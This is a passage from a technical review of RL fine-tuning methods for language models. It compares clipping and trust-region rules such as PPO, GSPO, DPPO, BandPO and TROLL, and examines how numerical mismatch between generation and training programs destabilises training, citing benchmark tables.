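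4. Divide the remaining gradient by the full number of answers, so that rejected ones count as zero.

Removing a single token's gradient leaves the two policies as far apart as before, which is the reason given for rejecting whole answers instead. But removing a whole answer's gradient does not bring the policies closer either.

The theorem therefore needs a precondition: the divergence must be at most δ in every context that the old policy can reach, including those missing from the batch. The error is then at most the smallest of the bounds, and a surrogate gain above that value guarantees improvement. But an answer can fail the test only if it contains a context that violates the precondition, so the mask removes answers only when the error bound no longer applies. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark. They see the mask as a way to detect violations and keep unreliable answers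 out of the gradient.

They recommend an acceptance rate above 70 per cent as a check on the precondition. But when the divergences are calculated exactly, even a 99 per cent rate disproves the precondition. Full acceptance doesn't prove it. If all 512 answers in a batch pass, up to about 0.6 per cent of the policy's answers could still be in violation, at 95 per cent confidence.

The test also comes before the gradient step, so, like clipping, it can't stop an oversized first step if the same software generates the answers and trains the model. Long answers fail the test more often because they contain more tokens. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the limit, 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers would pass but only 66 per cent of 4,096-token answers. The paper proposes variants that average over the answer to reduce the bias against long answers.

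A further result in the paper avoids the precondition. With r as the share of rejected answers and B as a bound on the error among accepted ones, it states that

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ masked surrogate gain − B − r − TV_ans

In this form, the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. The return from accepted answers can rise by at most TV_ans, so the masked surrogate gain is at most TV_ans + B, and the right-hand side is at most −r. The proof supports a stronger bound without the last term, because rejected answers can lower the return by at most r. A masked gain above B + r would then guarantee improvement.

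Keeping B small is then the difficulty. Without the precondition, Li, Liu and colleagues limit the logarithm of every ratio in an accepted answer to τ. The resulting bound includes the factor e^((T − t)τ) − 1. For an answer of 4,096 tokens and τ = 0.001, which keeps every ratio within about 0.1 per cent of 1, this factor reaches 59 at the start.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

The error formula also suggests that the limit should depend on a token's position. A change at token t can affect all T − t tokens after it, so the same distance can cause more error early in an answer than late. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method called CPPO, which applies two limits to the total variation distance TVₜ at each token:

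- wₜ TVₜ ≤ c
- w₁TV₁ + … + wₜTVₜ ≤ c + b(w₁ + … + wₜ₋₁)

The weight wₜ falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, so with c = 0.15 the permitted distance rises from 0.15 to about 0.19. The second condition limits the total drift over the text so far. Suppose b = 0.02 and the first five tokens have each moved by 0.04. Ignoring the small change in weights, the sixth token may then move by only 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.05. If a token exceeds either limit, CPPO removes its gradient, unless the gradient would bring the token's ratio back towards 1.

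With these limits, the theorem's penalty becomes

2R_max T(T − 1) · (c/0.8) · b

With the budget b, the factor c² in the penalty for a uniform limit becomes cb. In the settings for the largest model, c is 0.2, b is at least 0.02, and answers have up to about 16,000 tokens. The penalty is then about 2.6 million, which is an eighth of the penalty with the uniform limit but still millions of times the range of the reward.

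Like clipping, CPPO does not enforce the theorem's conditions, because other gradients can still move a token's probabilities. The program also estimates each distance using only the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, so it can underestimate the distance but not overestimate it. Mao and colleagues state that they use this estimate for the mask, not for the guarantee.

They tested the method by training four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 16 attempts per problem.

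| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Uniform distance limit (Qi and colleagues) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The uniform method used the same c and the same distance estimate, so the comparison isolates the effects of the weights and the budget. On the 1.7B model, each helped alone, and they helped more together. Assigning the same set of position limits to random tokens lowered the score. The order therefore seems to matter, even though the limit varies by only a quarter over an answer while the theoretical effect of a policy change falls to zero.

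The largest gain, 5.6 points, came with the longest answers, as the argument predicts, but that run also used the largest model. Mao and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same exams on which they report results, and they give no measure of variation between runs. The three exams contain a total of 90 problems, so the 1.9-point gain on the 1.7B base model is fewer than two problems.

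### Updates that work without a certificate

CPPO's results show that a method can perform well even where its guarantee is uninformative. A small example helps explain why. Suppose an answer of 4,096 tokens earns 1 if it mentions a required fact at least once, and the old policy mentions it with probability 0.0001 at each token. The old policy's expected return is 0.336. An update raises that probability by α at every token.

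| α | Surrogate gain | Penalty | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 34 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 3,355 | 0.66 |

All three updates raise the return, but the theorem guarantees this only for the first. The surrogate overstates the larger gains because it adds up the extra chance of a mention at every token, even though a second mention earns no further reward. It still correctly predicts that the return will rise. The theorem can't guarantee improvement for the larger updates because it must also hold for problems in which the changes at different tokens work against each other.

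A large penalty therefore does not predict failure or distinguish safe limits from unsafe ones. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, masking remained stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence but failed with a limit of 0.1 when they used no other limit. For a 4,096-token answer, the penalty in the classical bound is about 840,000 with a limit of 0.05 and 1.7 million with a limit of 0.1. Li, Tsu and colleagues conclude that the vanishing theorem does not rule out a useful positive limit, and they treat its size as a setting to tune.

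## Is one token's probability ratio the right thing to limit?

A sampled token's probability ratio is a poor measure of how far a language model's policy has moved, because it depends heavily on how likely the token was to begin with. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several other rules. Most of them improved training in their developers' own experiments, but none restores the improvement guarantee.

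### A rare token and a common token

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new probability | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| Probability ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Inside PPO's interval of 0.8 to 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |

If the rare token belongs to a good answer, PPO stops raising its probability at 0.00012. If the common token belongs to a bad answer, PPO stops lowering its probability at 0.792. PPO therefore lets the common token's probability change by nearly 10,000 times as much.

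Half the absolute difference between the ratio and 1 reliably estimates the total variation distance only when averaged over many samples, but PPO tests one sample at a time. For the common token, the single-sample estimate is 0.096, but the true distance is at least 0.19. For the rare token, the estimate is 49.5, but total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. Adding 0.3 to one token's score multiplies a probability of 0.0001 by 1.35, which is outside the interval, but multiplies a probability of 0.9 by only 1.03.

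### Which tokens PPO clips

When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15 under the old policy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *BandPO* that, early in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, up to 60 per cent of all clipping happened at the upper limit to tokens with probabilities below 0.2.

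*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on the company MiniMax's reasoning model, adds that clipping often affected words such as "Wait" and "However", which can mark a change of direction in an argument. Qi and colleagues' list of the 50 most frequently clipped tokens also includes "Wait", along with "the" and the comma. Because the list ranks tokens by count, tokens that are common in any text tend to rank higher, so it doesn't show that clipping affects reasoning words more than others.

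Qi and colleagues then tested whether these limits slow learning. They removed the limits only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1, and kept limits of 0.8 and 1.28 for the rest. Reward rose much faster. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy more random but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit gave a fast start, but the policy later lost its randomness and the reward fell. In this small model, unlikely tokens in bad answers therefore mattered at least as much as those in good ones.

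### Raising the upper limit or capping the weight

The simplest change is to raise only the upper limit. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this asymmetric clipping, typically with an interval of 0.8 to 1.28. This hardly changes the limit for the rare token, whose highest permitted probability rises from 0.00012 to 0.000128. A token with probability 0.08 can reach 0.102 instead of 0.096. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that letting that token's probability rise by 0.4 would require an upper limit of about 6, which would not limit how far a common token's probability could rise.

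*DAPO* reports a score of 50 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a 32-billion-parameter model. That result combines four techniques, so it is weak evidence about the effect of clipping alone. Li, Wang and colleagues changed only the clipping interval and found gains of 2 to 3 points on three models and a drop of 0.7 points on a fourth.

CISPO, the method from *MiniMax-M1*, never removes a token's gradient. Each token contributes

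min(r, c) · A · ∇log π(token)

where c is a cap on the ratio and the program treats min(r, c) as a constant. With c = 5, the rare token at a ratio of 100 still pushes its own probability up, with a weight of 5. The common token keeps pushing its probability down with a weight of 0.81. CISPO therefore limits how strongly one token can pull on the policy, but not how far the policy moves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as a trade-off that accepts some bias in exchange for less noise.

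In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company has kept the method. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms, but CISPO collapsed completely in one of Qi and colleagues' large runs.

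### Measuring the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the limit should apply to whole answers because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, calculates the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios:

s = (r₁r₂⋯r_T)^(1/T)

It clips s to between 0.9997 and 1.0004, and an answer that passes the relevant limit loses the gradient of every token.

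GSPO doesn't solve the problem of the two tokens. In a 1,000-token answer whose other probabilities stay the same, the rare token's rise gives s = 1.0046, which is above the limit, so GSPO drops the whole answer if it is a good one. The common token's fall gives s = 0.9998, which is within the limit. Changes in opposite directions also cancel, since ratios of 2 and 0.5 multiply to 1. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that GSPO can discard well-behaved tokens along with the rest of an answer and average away large local shifts.

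Zheng and colleagues object that a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct for the difference between two distributions and only adds noise. But a one-sample estimate can be noisy without being biased, and GSPO also has only one sample of each long answer. Taking the T-th root reduces the noise, but s no longer exactly corrects for the change in the answer's probability. When s is at its upper limit, a 1,000-token answer has become 1.5 times as likely and a 16,000-token answer about 600 times as likely.

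In the GSPO paper's experiments, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned more efficiently with GSPO than with GRPO, even though GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its subnetworks for each token. GSPO trained it properly without the extra technique that GRPO needed.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared near-copies of GSPO with and without s as a weight on the gradient, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected if the clipping interval is as narrow as Zheng and colleagues', because any s inside it is within 0.04 per cent of 1. GSPO's benefit seems to come from which answers it leaves out of the update.

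### Limiting the distance between distributions

DPPO, the method of Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's structure but replaces the ratio in the clipping test with an estimate of the distance between the two distributions. Storing the probabilities of every possible token would take too much memory, so DPPO groups all tokens except the sampled one. If p is the sampled token's old probability and q its new one, the two available measures are

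- total variation: | p − q |
- KL divergence: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

Grouping can hide differences but not create them, so neither measure exceeds the true distance. If the estimated distance exceeds the limit, DPPO removes the token's gradient unless that gradient would move the ratio towards 1.

The rare token has a total variation of 0.0099 and a KL divergence of 0.0095. For the common token, they are 0.19 and 0.18. Qi and colleagues' KL limit of 0.05 therefore blocks the common token's update and allows the rare one's, as intended. Their total variation limit was 0.2 in most large runs, which allows both updates. PPO with ε = 0.2 lets a token's probability p change by at most 0.2p, so a total variation limit of 0.2 is never stricter than PPO's. The advantage of the total variation version in those runs is therefore very unlikely to have come from restricting updates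 to common tokens.

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using asymmetric clipping, in five training settings based on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose faster and ended higher in all five. GRPO collapsed in one setting. The paper plots these results as curves, with 32 attempts per problem, but gives no table of final scores.

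DPPO performed similarly with total variation limits from 0.10 to 0.20 and KL limits from 0.05 to 0.15. Every version beat GRPO at every upper clipping limit the researchers tried for GRPO, so DPPO's advantage did not depend on one well-chosen limit.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

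| Model | Learned reward, step 150 | Learned reward, step 450 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4 | 69.4 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1 | 72.2 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 79.9 |

The AlpacaEval scores for the trained models come from step 150, because later versions scored lower even as their learned reward kept rising. DPPO's lead on the length-controlled score is also much smaller than its lead in reward.

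### Intervals that depend on the probability

BandPO sets a limit on the divergence and calculates the range of ratios a token could have within that limit. The range is wide when the token's old probability is small and narrow when it is close to 1. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that the extreme ratios occur when all the other tokens keep their relative proportions, which reduces the calculation to one unknown.

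When divergence is measured as the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, BandPO's interval contains exactly the ratios that pass DPPO's grouped test. Both papers also set the limit at 0.05, so the core rule is the same, although the training programs differ in other ways.

The scores below are average percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, with 32 attempts per problem.

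| Model | GRPO | Asymmetric clipping | BandPO | BandPO with looser limits on common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

The last column is the most direct test of the argument about likely tokens. Loosening the limits on these tokens to match asymmetric clipping lowered the score on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. On the two smallest models, it removed nearly all of BandPO's lead over asymmetric clipping. Tighter limits on likely tokens therefore seem to help, though the effect is small and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

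On the 3B model, which tokens were clipped mattered more than how many. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but almost none of those it clipped were unlikely tokens in good answers. At the end of training, its policy had about ten times the entropy of GRPO's.

### Projecting the distribution back

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. If the new distribution at a token is too far from the old one, the training objective uses the closest distribution within the limit instead:

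π_proj(a) ∝ π_old(a)^(η/(η+1)) · π_new(a)^(1/(η+1))

When η is 0, the new distribution is unchanged, and larger values pull it towards the old one. The program finds the η that just meets the limit. To save memory, it uses at most the 64 most likely tokens, plus the sampled one. Five to ten tokens usually hold 99.999 per cent of the probability.

TROLL calculates the gradient through the projection. Unlike with clipping, training can therefore still move probability among tokens without exceeding the limit, if there are more than two possible tokens.

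With the limits used in the experiments, and a limit of 0.05 for TROLL to match DPPO and BandPO, the rules stop pushing the two example tokens at these points:

| Rule | Highest probability of the rare token | Lowest probability of the common token |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.79 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.00013 | 0.79 |
| CISPO | No limit | No limit |
| GSPO, 1,000-token answer | 0.00015 | 0.73 |
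| DPPO, total variation limit of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| DPPO or BandPO, KL limit of 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.92 |
| TROLL, KL limit of 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.945 |

The GSPO figures are for the case where no other token in the answer changes. TROLL's range is narrower than DPPO's at the same limit because TROLL measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old one.

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With GRPO's advantages, replacing clipping with TROLL raised the success rate on held-out problems from 64.0 to 69.1 per cent, but on a set of other mathematics tests only from 54.1 to 55.1. With a value network, as in PPO, the gains were larger, from 60.2 to 71.5 on the held-out problems and from 50.8 to 59.1 on the other tests. TROLL projected about as many tokens as PPO clipped, so restraining more tokens does not explain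 the improvement. The experiments included no model with more than 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts model.

### What the rules have in common

Cai and colleagues describe many of these rules as combinations of two choices. One is a measure of distance, written as Σ p · f(r), where f is a convex function that equals zero at r = 1. Total variation uses f(r) = ½|r − 1|, and the KL divergence uses f(r) = −ln r. The other choice is how to estimate the distance from one sampled token:

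- the single-sample estimate, f(r), ignores how likely the token was
- the atomic estimate, p · f(r), weights the change by the token's old probability
- the binary estimate adds a term for all the other tokens grouped together

PPO and GRPO combine total variation with the single-sample estimate, and GSPO does the same for whole answers. DPPO's main version combines total variation with the binary estimate. Cai and colleagues match DAPO to the KL divergence with a single sample, because limiting ln r to between −0.23 and 0.23 keeps r between 0.79 and 1.26. The match is loose because the single-sample estimate, −ln r, is negative for every ratio above 1 and so sets no upper limit by itself. CISPO doesn't fit the scheme because it has no limit on policy change.

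Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each rule. The scores are percentages, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Four mathematics contests | Four coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.6 | 20.8 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO's clipping | 45.0 | 27.5 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| CISPO | 31.7 | 23.8 | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| GSPO | 42.9 | 28.7 | 35.1 | 53.7 |
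| DPPO | 46.7 | 32.5 | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| KL divergence, atomic estimate | 48.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 59.7 |

Taking the token's probability into account helped with all four distance measures tested. On average, the atomic estimate raised mathematics scores by 28 per cent over the single-sample estimate, and the binary estimate by 21 per cent. The gains on coding were 8 and 3 per cent respectively.

This experiment changes both what the limits measure and how strict they are. Cai and colleagues used the same numerical limit for all three distance estimates, and multiplying by p, which is at most 1, can only loosen the rule. In the best version, the common token's fall to 0.80 still passes because it scores 0.211, below the limit of 0.223. The results therefore support looser limits on unlikely tokens, but do not test whether common tokens need tighter ones.

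### How far to trust the comparisons

The fairest comparisons change only the limit within one training program, as Li, Wang and colleagues, Becker and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues did in their main experiments. Even these comparisons can favour the new method if it gets more tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues tried three limits for BandPO on two models, evaluating them on the same exams used for their reported results, but kept asymmetric clipping at its published settings. On the 3B model, BandPO with a limit of 0.03 or 0.10 scored slightly below asymmetric clipping.

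Zheng and colleagues say they tuned GRPO's interval carefully, but they chose the settings for both GRPO and GSPO. In later tests, GSPO beat GRPO in Cai and colleagues' experiments, where it ran with default settings, but scored zero on the 8-billion-parameter model in Becker and colleagues' experiments. A score of zero suggests unsuitable settings more than a flaw in the method.

DPPO has the best support from outside the group that proposed it. It scored higher than GRPO in Cai and colleagues' experiments and on all four models that Mao and colleagues trained, even though both groups were promoting other methods.

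### Why the guarantee does not return

Cai and colleagues extend TRPO's theorem to other measures of the distance between the old and new policies. The theorem limits the true distance in the worst state, but their algorithm estimates that distance from each sampled token and, like PPO's clipping, does not enforce the limit.

The binary estimate also misses changes that occur only among the actions that weren't sampled. In the earlier three-action example, the sampled action's ratio stays at 1 while the KL divergence becomes infinite, and neither DPPO's binary test nor BandPO's interval detects the change. Qi and colleagues tested a version of DPPO that tracks the 20 most likely tokens and would detect such a shift, but it performed about the same as the binary version.

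TROLL comes closest to enforcing a limit, because it projects nearly the whole distribution at each sampled position. But the projected policy is used only in the training objective. The network generates the next batch of answers without the projection, and its distribution can still lie outside the limit. Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the network towards the projection, which narrows the gap but doesn't always keep the network within the limit. Even a perfectly enforced KL limit of 0.05 per token would be far too loose for the bounds to guarantee an improvement on long answers.

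## What if the text came from a slightly different model than the one being trained?

The improvement theorems depend on how far the new policy is from the one that generated the text, and they assume that we know the generating policy exactly. In practice, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients, and the two assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same weights. Part of the measured probability ratio therefore comes from this training-inference mismatch and not from learning.

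### Where the differences come from

Generation programs such as vLLM and training programs such as FSDP often add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, has no value between 1 and 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds each time, the result is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 1.0078. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) notes that even changing how many answers are processed together can change the order of addition.

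Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. In one of the paper's examples, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs gave most of these tokens nearly the same probability, but at the word "that", the training program's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break, with a probability of 0.56. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

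Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive, because a router at each layer picks the experts with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.5000 and 0.5001, a rounding error can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with one that uses all its weights for every token. The typical difference between the programs was small in both models, but extreme differences were far more common in the mixture-of-experts model. They became more common when the programs chose different experts in more layers.

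The third source is asynchronous training, where answers can come from outdated weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used a system that sends new weights to the generating machines while they are still generating answers. The model continues each unfinished answer with the new weights but reuses intermediate results computed with the old ones, so no single set of weights produces the whole answer.

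### A false ratio of 900

Suppose that, before any update, the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900. Li, Liu and colleagues use this ratio to illustrate a swap of experts, but they print the two probabilities in reverse, which would give a ratio of 0.0011.

With a ratio of 900 and an advantage of +1, PPO's objective is min(900, 1.2) = 1.2, and the token contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1, the objective is min(−900, −1.2) = −900. PPO leaves large ratios unclipped when the advantage is negative so that it can correct moves in the wrong direction. Here the policy has not moved, but the gradient still pushes the token's probability down with 900 times the normal weight.

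The weight is correct on average, because the generation program picks the token once in 1,000 visits and 0.001 × 900 = 0.9, the probability of the token under the training program's policy. But the average squared weight is 0.001 × 900² = 810, so the gradient is extremely noisy in the rare batch that contains the token. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance in the mismatch ratio.

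Some rules remove or reduce this gradient, and others leave it in place:

| Rule | Weight of the token when its advantage is −1 |
|---|---|
| PPO, using the recorded generation probability | 900 |
| DPPO, using the recorded generation probability | 900 |
| CISPO with a cap of 5 | 5 |
| PPO, using a probability recomputed by the training program | 1 |
| The same, with a truncated correction of at most 2 | 2 |
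| Masking the whole answer | 0 |

DPPO leaves the gradient in place because, like PPO, it never blocks an update that moves a ratio towards 1.

### The effect on the guarantee

The mismatch sets a minimum for the distance in the theorem. In the example, the total variation distance between the generating and training policies is at least 0.899 before training changes anything. For answers of 4,096 tokens, the penalty is then about 27 million, and limiting the update cannot reduce it.

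The theorem also compares the old policy in the generation program with the new policy in the training program, but users and the next round of training get the new weights in the generation program. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in the new weights' performance between the two programs the deployment gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 on a 4,096-token answer would require an average distance between the programs of no more than 0.0000024 per token.

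There is some direct evidence that improvements get lost this way. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* checked the first ten steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. After the updates, 17.3 per cent of the tokens' log-probabilities had moved in the opposite direction to their advantages. When generation and training matched exactly, all of them moved in the right direction.

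### Training with no mismatch

The same researchers built VeXact to test whether the mismatch itself causes collapses. VeXact is a generation program that reproduces the training program's probabilities bit for bit. It uses the same model code and performs every addition in a fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. They first trained with REINFORCE, taking one gradient step per batch without clipping, so neither reused data nor clipping could affect the result.

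| 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Training reward | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to decline after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts also trained much more stably with VeXact, so the problem can occur without swapped experts.

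The researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO, taking four gradient steps per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, they tried both possible denominators for PPO's ratio. When the training program recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero. When they used the probabilities recorded during generation, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

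In the recomputed run, the usual measure of policy change, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies, stayed close to VeXact's while the reward was already falling. The training program calculates this divergence from its own probabilities, so it cannot include the disagreement with the generation program.

### Which updates cause the collapse?

Qi and colleagues ran a controlled test to find the updates responsible. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset. The initial model could solve all of the problems, so a stable method should eventually reach 100 per cent accuracy on them.

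Training can collapse even at the small learning rates used for language models, which are often around 10⁻⁶. A policy gradient with importance weights and no limit on the update collapsed, and so did CISPO. In both cases, the mismatch between the model that generated the text and the model being trained grew before the reward fell. DPPO kept this mismatch low and reached nearly perfect rewards.

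Stability also depended on which old probabilities were used. MiniRL, a PPO variant that clips relative to recomputed probabilities, collapsed. DPPO was stable with recorded probabilities, but it also collapsed when Qi and colleagues replaced them with recomputed ones and changed nothing else.

To narrow down the cause, they returned to the method without a limit and blocked only one kind of update. If an answer had a negative advantage and the training program's current probability for a token was at least 0.5 below the recorded one, the token contributed no gradient. This was enough to stabilize training, although such tokens made up at most 0.5 per cent of updates. Training collapsed again when they raised the threshold to 0.8, and also when they measured the drop from recomputed probabilities.

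This collapse came from continuing to push down tokens that the generation program still considered likely. A drop of at least 0.5 means a ratio of at most 0.5, so the mask would leave alone the token in the earlier example, whose false ratio of 900 comes from a training probability that is far too high. Large gradients from the unclipped side, as in that example, are a real possibility, but they did not cause this collapse.

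Blocking those updates may not be enough in other settings. When PPO computes its ratio from recorded probabilities, its ordinary clipping also removes the gradient of a token in a bad answer once the ratio falls below 0.8. The GRPO run with recorded probabilities in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* used this clipping and the same kind of test, but its reward still fell by more than half.

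### Masking whole answers in practice

Li, Liu and colleagues tested their masking rule on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, using vLLM for generation and FSDP for training. They trained the model with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, with 16 answers per prompt and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They tracked the mismatch as the absolute difference between each answer's average token log-probability under the two policies.

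PPO clipping did worse than token-level importance weights without clipping, as the mismatch grew larger and the score on the 2025 AIME fell. Training stayed stable with a limit of 0.001 on an answer's average KL divergence, as it did with the limit of 0.05 on the answer's largest KL divergence. When the limits were doubled, neither kept training stable on its own, but the two together did. The limit on the largest divergence removes answers with one extreme token, and the limit on the average removes answers with many moderate differences.

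This model has no experts, so routing cannot explain the instability. The experiment covers one model and one type of task, and the paper plots the results as curves without reporting variation between runs. The results support masking as a practical filter, but they don't support the theorem behind it.

### Two jobs for the old policy

The case for recomputed probabilities goes back to Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. They point out that PPO's old policy has two jobs. It corrects for the fact that another policy chose the actions, and it serves as the starting point for limiting the update. Only the first job requires the policy that generated the data. Their decoupled objective uses a separate policy for each:

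(π_recent / π_data) · min( uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where u = π_new / π_recent

Suppose the policy that generated the data gave an action a probability of 0.2, a recent policy gives it 0.3, and the new policy gives it 0.33. Ordinary PPO calculates a ratio of 0.33/0.2 = 1.65 and clips the action if it is a good one. Decoupled PPO calculates u = 0.33/0.3 = 1.1, leaves the action unclipped and multiplies its contribution by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

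Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by delaying the data. When they treated the recent policy as if it had generated the data, training became very unstable after even a short delay. When they used the data-generating policy for both purposes, learning slowed, though the more conservative updates helped when the data were very old. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps.

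They conclude that the speed of policy change matters, not the distance from the policy that generated the data. This conflicts with both the improvement theorem, whose error depends on that distance, and the collapse of decoupled DPPO. But the two experiments tested different problems, old data and numerical mismatch. Old data come from an earlier version of the policy, whose probabilities the program can compute exactly. With a numerical mismatch, the policy that generates the next batch differs from the one the optimizer improves, even if the data are fresh. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites work by Marek and Ryabinin, who found that corrections such as PPO clipping can handle old data but fail under numerical mismatch.

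*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* takes a third position, that clipping matters much more in GRPO than the importance weights do. That fits the idea of limiting how fast the policy changes, but not the immediate instability that Hilton and colleagues saw with incorrect weights.

### Truncated importance weights

Yao and colleagues kept the recomputed probabilities for clipping and added a correction for the mismatch. They multiply each token's gradient by min(k, C), where k is the recomputed old probability divided by the recorded one. The cap C prevents a token with a ratio of 900 from dominating the batch, but it introduces some bias. In a 2025 post, they report that this correction improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

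The correction also makes faster generation possible. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, a lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that generation took about 70 per cent of the training time in their 32-billion-parameter setting. Generating with 8-bit numbers is faster but increases the mismatch. With truncated weights, 8-bit generation matched the performance of 16-bit generation. When the mismatch was small, the correction did not always help, though it did no harm, and on simple tasks the mismatch may be negligible.

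Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found in their test that adding truncation made both the plain policy gradient and MiniRL collapse sooner. They suspect that truncation mainly weakens the learning signal from unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most.

Yu and colleagues support this explanation and propose a cap that depends on the token. They describe the mismatch as a shift ε in the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and derive

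k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

where p is the training program's probability. A shift that multiplies the odds by 3 gives k = 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1, but only k = 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. In their measurements, the typical size of the shift hardly depended on p. A fixed cap on k therefore mostly truncates unlikely tokens, even when the two programs disagree no more about them than about others. Their method, CIS, uses a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.23 at p = 0.9.

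They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics tests over three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5, 2.7B active | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
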